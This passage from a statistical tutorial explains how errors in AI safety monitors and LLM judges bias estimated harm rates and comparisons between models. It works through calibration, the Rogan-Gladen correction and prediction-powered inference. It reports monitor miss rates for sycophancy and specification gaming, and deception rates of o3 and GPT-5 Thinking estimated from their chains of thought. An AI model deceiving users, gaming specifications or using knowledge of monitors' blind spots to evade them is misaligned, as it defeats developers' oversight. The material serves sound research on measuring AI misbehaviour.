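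A developer can restore the order by giving the monitor only the part of the transcript before the user's reaction. This helps, but the premise can still fail, because a user who is irritable from the first message may both trigger a false flag and complain later. The regression would therefore also need a covariate for the user's early tone. The shortened transcript may leave out evidence of harm, which would lower the monitor's sensitivity.

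### A false effect of harm on complaints

Suppose harm has no effect on complaints. Users complain in 1% of conversations, harmful or not, and 1% of conversations are harmful. The monitor has a sensitivity of 80% throughout, but its false-positive rate is 1% without a complaint and 5% with one. A million conversations then give these counts:

| | Conversations | Harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged |
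|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 495 |
| No complaint | 990,000 | 9,900 | 7,920 | 9,801 |

The monitor flags 18,296 conversations, and 575 of them (3.1%) contain a complaint, compared with 0.96% of unflagged conversations. Complaints are therefore 2.2 percentage points more common in flagged conversations, even though harm has no effect on complaints.

Regression calibration replaces the flag with the correct probability of harm, which is 43.7% for flagged conversations and 0.2% for the rest. It then attributes the 2.2-point gap in complaint rates to the 43.5-point gap in harm, so the estimated effect is 2.2 / 0.435 = 5.0 points. The 95% interval would be roughly 4.4 to 5.6 points, even with an exact calibration. A researcher would conclude that harm raises the complaint rate from about 1% to about 6%.

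The correction makes the error worse because it treats the whole observed gap as a diluted effect of harm, so it enlarges the real and false parts by the same factor. If harm raised the complaint rate by 10 points, the estimate would be 15 points. Smaller differences in error rates also matter. If the false-positive rate on conversations with a complaint were 2% instead of 5%, the false effect would still be 1.3 points, which is more than the entire complaint rate.

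### Toxic comments and identity

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found this problem in real data. They compared labels from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, with human labels for 448,000 comments from news sites. People had also labelled whether the writer of each comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly labelled comments as toxic more often when the writer disclosed such an identity. The correlation between disclosure and misclassification was only 0.12.

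This was enough to change the results in both roles. With toxicity as the outcome, likes had a small negative estimated effect using Perspective's labels, but no detectable effect using the human labels. With toxicity as an exposure in a model of identity disclosure, using Perspective's labels obscured a relationship between likes and disclosure. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that used such classifiers. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its estimates for misclassification.

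They then simulated a classifier with 74% accuracy whose errors depended on the outcome. The uncorrected slope had the wrong sign, and a version of regression calibration did not recover the true slope either. Two methods that use the outcome did:

- **Multiple imputation** models the true exposure given the score, the outcome and the covariates. It then draws several sets of plausible true values, runs the regression on each set and combines the results.
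- **Maximum likelihood** models the score given the true exposure, the outcome and the covariates, and fits this error model together with the outcome regression.

Adding the outcome Y to the calibration model makes regression calibration overestimate the effect of harm. Suppose again that harm raises the complaint rate by 10 points. Replacing each flag with the probability of harm, given the flag and whether there was a complaint, would give an estimate of about 29 points. These probabilities have the same covariance with complaints as true harm does, but they vary much less, so the slope is too steep. Imputation avoids this by using the probabilities to draw a yes or no for harm in each conversation, which restores the missing variation.

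Using the outcome requires enough labels to learn how the errors depend on it. In the simulations, half of all items had the exposure, and 100 to 400 items had labels. If 1% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 400 labeled conversations would include about four harmful ones, too few to estimate how sensitivity changes with the outcome.

### Two systems with the same true rate

Safety researchers often compare systems by their attack success rate, the share of adversarial tests in which a judge finds that the system behaved undesirably. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example of how this can mislead. Two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected scores are 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B.

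Those figures determine the judge's error rates. Its sensitivity is 76% on A and 90% on B, and its false-positive rate is 16% on A and 30% on B:

- System A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- System B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

Accuracy can't reveal the difference because it counts both kinds of mistake together, whereas in a rate they offset each other. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. The bias in one group's rate is

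bias = false-positive rate × (1 − true rate) − miss rate × true rate

and the error in a comparison is the difference between the two groups' biases. Here the bias is −4 points for A and +10 points for B, so the comparison is off by 14 points. Dividing the gap by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.6 for both systems, would increase it to 23 points.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier researchers who noticed that two judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often labelled a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful. This rarely happened with other models. Judges may also score outputs from their own model too favourably, or make different errors on long and short responses. Yet Chouldechova and colleagues find that studies rarely assess a judge's performance separately for each system, and report it even less often.

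*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides an example that concerns correct answers rather than harm. Two language models graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. For one judge, Mistral Large, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

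| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse, as in the complaints example. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

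Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity minus the false-positive rate for each model, along with the difference between models and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a warning against sharing a calibration, but one that includes zero doesn't show that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. The example from Chouldechova and colleagues would also pass this check, since sensitivity minus the false-positive rate is 0.6 for both systems. It is therefore important to compare the two rates separately.

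A monitor's error rates can also differ between prompts to the same models. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and used an automatic scorer to identify responses with unsupported claims. The scorer did well overall, with an F1 (which combines precision and recall) of 0.92 on a balanced sample of 288 responses, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt.

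In a separate set of 300 matched cases, the scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims when the follow-up prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it was neutral. With reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8). The reference labels came from another language model, so the study can measure how much two automatic scorers disagree but not which was right.

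### Error rates by type of misbehaviour

A monitor's error rates can differ between systems simply because the systems misbehave in different ways. For AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues collected 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and paired each with a harmless response. The examples include safety violations, such as harmful advice and insecure code; sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because of a misleading hint; and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in the task. The table shows miss rates, followed by false-positive rates, for four monitors that gave only a yes-or-no verdict.

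| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

Suppose two AI models misbehave equally often, but 80% of model A's misbehaviour is safety violations and 20% is sycophancy, while model B has the opposite mix. DeepSeek-V3 would catch 93% of A's misbehaviour and 73% of B's. GPT-4o-mini would catch 55% of A's and 67% of B's, so the choice of monitor could decide which model looks worse. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) notes more generally that language models have different error patterns, so the size and direction of the bias depend on which one a researcher uses.

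These monitors are no longer among the strongest, and their false-positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because the benchmark's harmless responses often answer requests designed to provoke misbehaviour. But a monitor that makes fewer errors doesn't necessarily have more equal error rates across types of misbehaviour. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on safety violations in code, its miss rate for those violations fell from 59% to 0%, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose to 86%.

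A monitor's error rates also depend on its instructions. When DeepSeek-V3 had to quote evidence for its verdicts, its false-positive rate rose from 47% to 69% for safety violations but fell from 21% to 15% for sycophancy. A developer who changes the prompt therefore needs to measure the error rates again for each type of behavior.

### Calibrating within many groups at once

If errors depend on something observable, such as the topic or length of a response, the researcher can include it in Z. But as the number of such features grows, their combinations soon outnumber the labels. Multicalibration, a method from machine learning, instead requires one score to be approximately calibrated within each of many specified groups, which may overlap. For each group and each range of scores, the average difference between the true label and the score must be close to zero.

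*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to judges that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The method takes the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two texts differ. It then searches human-labelled comparisons for groups in which the confidence is systematically wrong, and adjusts that confidence. The researchers tested it on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons and measured miscalibration in the worst group for three known biases.

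| Bias in the judge | Median reduction with multicalibration | Largest median reduction with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a response | 64% | 36% |
| Length of a response | 60% | 22% |
| Response from the judge's own model family | 46% | 31% |

The method achieved this without the three biases being named. Naming them reduced the errors further, by an average of 32% for length. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4.6 points on average compared with its raw scores.

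The guarantees are weaker for rare groups, and the method can miss a bias that does not show up in the numerical summary. The remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest dataset and 13.4% on the smallest, though some of the 13.4% may be noise from measuring it on so few comparisons. The tests covered only choices between two responses, so the results may not carry over to a monitor that looks for rare harm with a few hundred labels.

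Multicalibration is most useful when harm is the outcome. If the groups include each AI model compared, each model's average score approximately equals its harm rate, and this avoids the shrinking of gaps between models that pooled calibration causes. When harm is the exposure, multicalibration doesn't make the score independent of the outcome, so in the complaints example, a score calibrated within every topic and language could still produce the false 5-point effect.

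Grouping conversations by whether they drew a complaint would help only if the researcher also reversed the question and asked how harm rates differ between the groups. The calibrated scores would then give the correct harm rate, 1%, for both groups, which shows that harm and complaints are unrelated. Using the same scores as an exposure would exaggerate any real effect, which is why regression calibration can't include the outcome.

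### Testing the premise with labels

If the labelled sample also records the outcome, a researcher can run the test that Horick and colleagues applied to house dust, adding the score to an outcome model that already contains true harm and the covariates:

Y = α + βH + γZ + δS + ε

If the premise holds and the rest of the model is correct, δ is zero. When the score is the outcome, the equivalent test compares sensitivity and false-positive rates between groups.

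The test has little power when harm is rare. In the complaints example, 1,000 random labels would include about 10 harmful conversations and 10 flagged harmless ones. Complaints occur in 4.8% of flagged harmless conversations and 0.96% of unflagged harmless ones, but 10 flagged harmless conversations would contain only about 0.5 complaints on average. 10,000 labels would include about 103 flagged harmless conversations, with five complaints on average instead of the one expected under the premise. The test would then detect the problem about three times in four.

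Crayton's study had the same difficulty even though unsupported claims were common. False-positive rates ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, but a test of whether they were equal gave p = 0.105. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two prompts would take about 292 responses per prompt that contain no unsupported claim. A non-significant result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence for the premise.

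Developers can test false-positive rates more efficiently because they already know the score and the outcome for every conversation. If reviewers labeled 200 flagged conversations with a complaint and 200 without, they would find that about 86% of those with a complaint and 55% of those without were harmless. The monitor flags 5.75% of all conversations with a complaint and 1.79% of the others, so false alarms make up about 5% of conversations with a complaint and 1% of those without. These shares are close to the two false-positive rates because nearly all conversations are harmless, and 400 labels are enough to tell the rates apart. Sensitivity remains hard to test because reviewers would have to read about 500 unflagged conversations to find one harmful case that the monitor missed.

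Errors in the labels can also distort the test's result. If reviewers read the same complaint as the monitor and make the same mistake, the test will miss it. Random mistakes by reviewers can instead cause a false alarm. The score then contains information about true harm that the labels lack, so it can predict the outcome even when the premise holds.

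## Carrying a calibration over to new traffic or a new model

Labels are expensive, so a developer who has calibrated a monitor on one month's traffic will want to reuse the calibration next month, or on the next model. Reuse is safe only if some relation between the score and true harm stays the same in the new data. Researchers usually assume one of two things:

- **Stable calibration.** Items with a given score are as likely to be harmful as before. For a flag, this means that precision stays the same, and so does the share of harmful items among the unflagged. Anyone who applies an old m(S, Z) to new data relies on this assumption.
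- **Stable error rates.** Harmful items get the same spread of scores as before, and so do harmless items. For a flag, sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same.

If the harm rate changes, the precision of an imperfect but informative monitor changes too, even when its error rates stay fixed. According to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of cases contained a fault, but 63% would be correct if 5% did.

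### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978 that relies on stable error rates. Let p be the flagged share, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and θ the harm rate. The earlier formula for the flagged share then reads

p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ

Solving for θ gives the corrected harm rate:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Under stable calibration, the estimate is instead

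θ = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

where a is the precision and b is the share of unflagged items that are harmful.

When the flagged share changes, the stable-calibration formula multiplies the change by a − b, and the Rogan-Gladen correction divides it by s − f. Both differences are less than 1, so the first estimate moves by less than the flagged share does and the second moves by more.

The earlier monitor, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, flags 1.79% of all conversations when 1% are harmful. If the flagged share rises to 2.58% the next month, assuming stable calibration gives a new harm rate of 1.35%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 2%.

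The flags alone are not enough to tell which is right. If harmful conversations have become twice as common but are otherwise no different, the answer is 2%. If instead users are having more conversations of the kind that triggers flags, and 45% of those are harmful, as before, the answer is 1.35%.

The formula that assumes stable calibration can't give an estimate above 44.7% for this monitor, even if every conversation becomes harmful. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a negative estimate whenever the monitor flags less than 1% of conversations.

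*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the agent runs it reads, so they do not in general carry over from one agent to another. Fiedler points out that if they did, a developer could measure them once and evaluate any number of new models without further human labels. To replace the judge, the developer would only have to run the new judge on the items people have already labelled.

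### What would keep each relation stable

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, connect each assumption to a causal account. In one, the true category produces the text, as when a customer decides whether to recommend a product and then writes a review expressing that opinion. If recommendations become rarer, there are fewer positive reviews, but they read as they did before, so a classifier that sees only the text keeps its error rates.

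In the other case, the text produces the category. For example, readers decide whether a review is helpful by looking at its length, tone and pictures. If reviews get longer, readers may find more of them helpful, but they would still judge any particular review the same way.

A monitor's calibration can change even if reviewers would label every item exactly as before, because different texts can get the same score. Suppose a monitor gives 0.6 both to violent jokes and to real threats. If jokes become more common relative to threats, a smaller share of the items that score 0.6 will be harmful.

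Either assumption can hold for a monitor. If a new model deceives users less often but in the same ways, the monitor's error rates should be stable. If the model is unchanged but users bring it a different mix of requests, stable calibration may be the better assumption, as long as the items at each score are still of the same kind. A new model with a different style of writing could break both assumptions.

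Wu and Resnick simulated both stories with a strong and a weak classifier. They drew up to 2,000 labels from an old dataset of 20,000 items and estimated the rate of positives in a new dataset of the same size. To apply the assumption of stable error rates to continuous scores, they mixed the old score distributions for positive and negative items and looked for the share of positives that best matched the new scores.

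| What was stable | Classifier | Old rate | New rate | Estimate with stable calibration | Estimate with stable error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Error rates | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Calibration | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

The wrong assumption caused an error of only a few points with the strong classifier. With the weak one, the estimate either left out nearly all of a 40-point rise or put a 2-point rise at 67 points.

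A monitor for rare harm can behave like the weak classifier even when its error rates look good. For the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate, stable calibration gave an estimated rise of about a third when harm had actually doubled.

### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022. They had labels for about 1,150 comments per platform, all from August 2021, with five crowdworkers voting on each comment. The scores came from Perspective, the toxicity classifier that TeBlunthuis and colleagues also studied. Overall, they estimated that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit.

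The choice of assumption mattered far more than sampling error. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X appeared more toxic than Reddit assuming stable calibration, but less toxic assuming stable error rates.

In May 2022, Perspective accidentally began returning much lower scores for many comments, which allowed a partial test. Wu and Resnick calibrated the old and new versions separately on the same labelled comments. People probably did not become more polite that week, so a good method should give similar estimates before and after the switch. The estimates made by assuming stable calibration changed little, while those made by assuming stable error rates fell sharply.

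Wu and Resnick take this as one reason to prefer stable calibration for toxicity, and they recommend comparing two classifiers as a general check. However, the check favours stable calibration because that method pulls every estimate towards the rate in the labelled data. Two weak classifiers will therefore agree even if both miss a large change. In the simulation where the true rate rose to 60%, for example, many weak classifiers could have agreed on about 24%.

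Calibration also differed between platforms. A comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be labeled toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter/X, so a calibration that is stable over time on one platform may still be wrong for another.

### Deception by o3 and GPT-5

Published safety figures can depend just as much on the choice of assumption. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) compared how often two reasoning models, o3 and the newer GPT-5 Thinking, deceived users. A monitor read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's on conversations representative of real use. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its sensitivity at 84%.

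Those two accuracy figures come from a different sample, "an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations". The card does not state what share of those conversations were deceptive or which model produced them. The following calculation is therefore only an illustration. It assumes that the figures apply to o3's responses in real use.

Of all o3 responses, 0.81 × 4.8% = 3.89% would be both flagged and deceptive. The monitor would catch 84% of deceptive responses, so the corrected rate is 3.89% / 0.84 = 4.6%. Missed deceptive responses would make up 0.74% of all responses, and false flags 0.91%. These errors nearly cancel, so the correction barely changes o3's rate.

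For GPT-5 Thinking, the result depends on what stays stable:

- With stable calibration, 81% of flagged responses and 0.78% of unflagged ones are deceptive, which gives 0.81 × 2.1% + 0.0078 × 97.9% = 2.5%.
- With stable error rates, the sensitivity is 84% and the false-positive rate 0.96%, which gives (2.1 − 0.96) / (84 − 0.96) = 1.4%.

The flags suggest that deception fell by 56% from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. The corrected fall is 47% if the calibration is stable between the two models, and 70% if the error rates are stable instead.

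Multiplying each model's flagged share by the precision (0.81) and dividing by the sensitivity (0.84) assumes that both stay the same across models. The result for GPT-5 Thinking would be 2.0%, but the assumption holds only if the false-positive rate falls from 0.96% to 0.41%, and neither causal story would explain that drop.

The missing details about the internal dataset matter because the false-positive rate implied by the monitor's precision and sensitivity depends on how many of the dataset's conversations were deceptive. If half were, a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84% would imply a false-positive rate of nearly 20%. With the same error rates on real traffic, the monitor would have flagged at least that share of responses, but it flagged only 2.1%. The error rates could carry over only if fewer than about one in ten conversations in the dataset were deceptive.

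There is also evidence that the monitor's error rates might differ between the two models. In a section added to the card in April 2026, OpenAI reports that misbehaviour is on average easier to detect from GPT-5 Thinking's chain of thought than from o3's. The measure of detectability combines sensitivity with the false-positive rate. If GPT-5 Thinking's sensitivity were higher than 84%, its true rate would be below 1.4%, but if its false-positive rate were lower than 0.96%, it would be above 1.4%.

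OpenAI has also estimated rates of disallowed content on production-like traffic for later models, including GPT-5.5, so the same question arises for newer figures.

### Intervals for a corrected rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to language-model judges and derive a confidence interval for it. In the notation used above, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

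[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of scored items, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful items. The three terms in the square bracket reflect uncertainty in the flagged share, the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

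When harm is rare, most of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the false-positive rate. In the GPT-5 illustration, suppose the developer has labels for 500 honest responses and 50 deceptive ones, and enough scores to treat the flagged share as exact. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone gives the 1.4% estimate a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, while uncertainty in the sensitivity contributes less than 0.1 points.

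The denominator, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, magnifies all three terms if the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that this difference was 0.43 for one judge and 0.14 for another when they compared answers from Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The correction would magnify an error in the flagged share about twofold for the first judge and sevenfold for the second.

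Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with 1,000 scored answers and 200 labels. It contained the true value about 95% of the time at every true rate. Intervals from the raw scores almost never did, except near the few rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancel. They then estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. Those intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

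With intervals this wide, the judge may not help at all. A developer who already has a random labelled sample could ignore the judge and report the share of harmful items in the sample. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven judges in Chatbot Arena, and human labels alone gave the more precise estimate every time. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the judge was accurate enough to help.

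Their formula shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction performs poorly when harm is rare. With a harm rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the corrected estimate has a standard error 36% larger than the labels alone would give, even with unlimited scores. The correction is therefore useful for such a monitor mainly because it can reuse labels from elsewhere, but its assumption is hardest to check when the labels are reused.

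Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the true rate differs between the labelled and the new data. Their simulation keeps the judge's error rates fixed, so it cannot show whether real error rates stay fixed. They acknowledge that the length or style of responses could change the judge's error rates, and suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long responses.

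### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, start from stable calibration but use new labels to test it for each system. They collected responses to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts under five policies, meaning combinations of a model and its instructions:

- a base policy using Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta;
- a copy of the base policy with a different random seed;
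- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B;
- the base model with a different system prompt;
- a policy designed to give confusing, low-quality answers.

A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every response. GPT-5 also graded every response, and its grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, served as the reference standard, which the paper calls the oracle. The experiment therefore measured quality rather than harm, and it treated another model's grades as the truth.

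The calibration predicts the oracle's grade from the judge's score and, in the recommended version, the length of the response. A final step, isotonic regression, ensures that the predicted grade never falls as the index built from these inputs rises, and that the average prediction equals the average grade in the labelled sample. Landesberg and Narayan varied the labelled share from 5% to 100% and repeated each setting 50 times.

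Intervals based on the raw judge scores never contained the true average. Calibration reduced the typical error by 72%, but intervals computed as if the fitted calibration were exact contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the calibration in every bootstrap round and correcting the estimate by the average prediction error in the labelled sample raised this coverage to about 95%. These figures exclude the deliberately unhelpful policy, for which the calibration failed.

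The benefit for rankings was smaller. Across all settings, raw scores ordered 90.9% of policy pairs correctly, and calibration on score and length raised this to 94.4%.

**The residual test.** For each policy, Landesberg and Narayan took the difference between the oracle's grade and the calibrated score, called the residual, and tested whether its average was zero. The logic is simple, because

true average = average calibrated score + average residual

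so the average residual is exactly the bias in the policy's estimated quality. This requires less than stable calibration at every score, since errors at different scores may cancel.

The calibration from the base policy passed for the copy, the larger model and the changed prompt, but failed for the unhelpful policy. The average residual there was −0.31, meaning the calibrated scores overstated that policy's quality by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. All five policies received the same user prompts, so a calibration can fail on a new model even when users behave exactly as before.

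Another experiment used programming tasks, where unit tests rather than a model determined whether the code was correct. When GPT-4o mini judged its own code, the average residual was −0.065, which was statistically significant and indicates that it graded itself too generously.

The main oracle was GPT-5, so the residuals cannot reveal mistakes that GPT-5 shares with the cheap judge. Landesberg and Narayan expect developers to use human raters or real outcomes as the oracle in practice.

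They also compared their calibration with the Rogan-Gladen correction on 9,999 human votes between pairs of answers. When the labelled and new data had the same mix, the typical error was 0.004 for calibration and 0.061 for Rogan-Gladen at its best threshold. Rogan-Gladen was less accurate because it reduces each score to a yes or no, and because sensitivity minus the false-positive rate was only about 0.4.

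The result reversed when they changed the mix of the labelled data. In the new data, the first answer won 51% of votes. When it won 30% in the labelled data, the calibrated estimate was 14 points too low, and when it won 70%, the estimate was 14 points too high. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. The experiment suited Rogan-Gladen because choosing labelled items by their true category preserves the error rates. A developer who assembles a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items is also choosing items by their true category.

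Wu and Resnick note that selecting items for review by score, for example by reading mostly flagged conversations, preserves the calibration but distorts error rates computed directly from the labelled sample. To recover the correct error rates, the developer has to combine the calibration with the scores of all traffic.

### How many new labels a test needs

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy for the residual test. The number depends on the size of the error that the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an average residual δ at the 5% significance level, the usual approximation is

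labels needed ≈ 7.85 × (variance of the residuals) / δ²

If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, fewer than ten labels would be enough to detect a shift of 0.31, and about 200 would be enough to detect a shift of 0.05. The recommendation is therefore reasonable for quality grades.

A sample of 200 random labels is far too small to check the calibration when harm is rare. In the example where harm doubles from 1% to 2%, the carried-over calibration gives 1.35%, so the average residual is 0.65 percentage points. A sample of 200 would contain four harmful conversations on average, compared with the 2.7 predicted by the calibration. Detecting a difference of this size would take about 2,000 random labels.

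Checking precision takes far fewer labels than checking how much deception the monitor misses. In the GPT-5 illustration, 81% of GPT-5 Thinking's flagged responses are deceptive under stable calibration, but only 55% under stable error rates. Labeling about 25 random flagged responses would usually be enough to tell these figures apart, but it wouldn't measure the deception that the monitor missed. Among unflagged responses, 0.78% are deceptive under stable calibration and 0.23% under stable error rates, and distinguishing those figures would take about 1,500 labels.

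As with the tests for non-differential error, passing on a small sample is weak evidence. The confidence interval for the average residual is more informative because it shows how large an undetected error could be.

### What the residual test cannot detect

Errors can cancel and leave an average residual of zero, as with the earlier score that was right overall but wrong for both code and personal matters. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing subgroups separately and checking the residuals within ten bands of the score, though each additional test needs its own labels.

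The test is also too weak for regressions in which harm is the exposure, because the average can be correct even when the probability of harm is wrong at some combinations of score and covariates. Harm labels alone are also not enough to determine whether the monitor's errors on the new model depend on the outcome.

New data may also contain scores that hardly occurred in the labelled sample. Isotonic regression then extends the last fitted value, so the most extreme conversations all get the same probability of harm. Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting absolute levels when more than 5% of scores lie outside the labelled range and the curve is flat at its ends. Even within that range, a calibration curve of the wrong shape can give a biased average if the mix of scores changes, much as in Szpiro and Paciorek's first compatibility condition.

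When labels for the new model are lacking, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends reporting a set of possible values instead of a single corrected rate. The estimates from the two stability assumptions are a reasonable starting point, but the true rate may fall outside the range between them. Suppose the new model's reasoning revealed less than o3's, and the monitor therefore had a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. A flagged share of 2.1% would then imply a true rate of 3.8%, above both the 1.4% and the 2.5% in the illustration.

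## Correcting with randomly sampled labels instead of an error model

Most of the corrections so far assume something about the monitor's errors, for example that they are unrelated to the outcome or equally common for two AI models. A developer who can label a random sample of the items under study doesn't need such an assumption. The developer first computes the statistic from the monitor's scores on all items, then computes it twice on the labelled sample, once from true harm and once from scores. The correction is the true-harm result minus the score result, which the developer adds to the statistic for all items.

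### Prediction-powered inference for a harm rate

For a harm rate, this is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023:

estimated harm rate = average score on the unlabelled items + average of (H − S) in the labelled sample

Suppose 30% of the conversations in a category are harmful. The monitor flags 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, so it flags 31% of all conversations in the category. In a random sample of 200, it flags 35%, and reviewers find that 33% are harmful. The corrected estimate is 31% + (33% − 35%) = 29%. The sample had a higher share of flagged conversations than the whole category, so the reviewers' 33% was probably too high, and the correction lowers it.

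Over many random samples, the average score is the same in the labelled and unlabelled items, so the scores cancel and leave the average of H. This holds even for a monitor that flags at random, as long as nobody tuned it on the same labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the variance for a yes-or-no flag. In the notation of the Rogan-Gladen correction, with flagged share p, harm rate θ, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, it is

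variance = p(1 − p)/n + [θ(1 − s) + (1 − θ)f − (p − θ)²]/m

where n is the number of unlabelled items and m the number of labelled ones. The first two terms in the square bracket add up to the share of items that the monitor gets wrong, here 13%. With plentiful scores, only the part divided by m matters. The standard error with 200 labels is then 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the labels alone.

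A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the scores a weight λ:

estimated harm rate = share harmful in the labelled sample + λ × (average score on unlabelled items − average score on labelled items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the monitor. With plentiful scores, the best λ for a flag is its precision minus the share of unflagged items that are harmful. In the example this is 77% − 9%, which is 0.69 when calculated from the unrounded figures. The estimate becomes 33% − 0.69 × 4 points = 30.2%, and the standard error falls to 2.3 points.

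The plain version can give a less precise estimate than the labels alone. Gronsbell and colleagues derive a general condition for when it helps, and for a flag, the best λ must exceed one half. A monitor can't meet this condition if fewer than half of its flags are correct, which is common when harm is rare.

For a single harm rate, the tuned version hardly differs from calibration. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that in large samples the tuned version is as precise as the average calibrated score over all items, and that no other standard estimator is more precise without further assumptions. The plain version is less precise, and the Rogan-Gladen correction is even less precise. In the example, the Rogan-Gladen standard error would be 3.4 points, slightly larger than if the monitor were ignored.

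The researchers also compared the methods on three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. For each pair, they used human votes for a random 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons, and they repeated this for 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Average width of 90% intervals, in points |
|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 27 to 30 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
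| Rogan-Gladen correction | 76 to 96 |

All three contained the true win rate at least about 90% of the time, while intervals from the raw judgments in some cases never did. But the usual formula for 41 to 49 human votes alone gives an interval 23 to 26 points wide, so these results give no evidence that using the judges reduced the human labelling needed.

### Predict-Then-Debias for regressions

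The same idea works for a regression slope, including one in which harm is the exposure. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, call the method Predict-Then-Debias and trace it to a 2000 paper by Chen and Chen. The researcher fits the intended regression three times:

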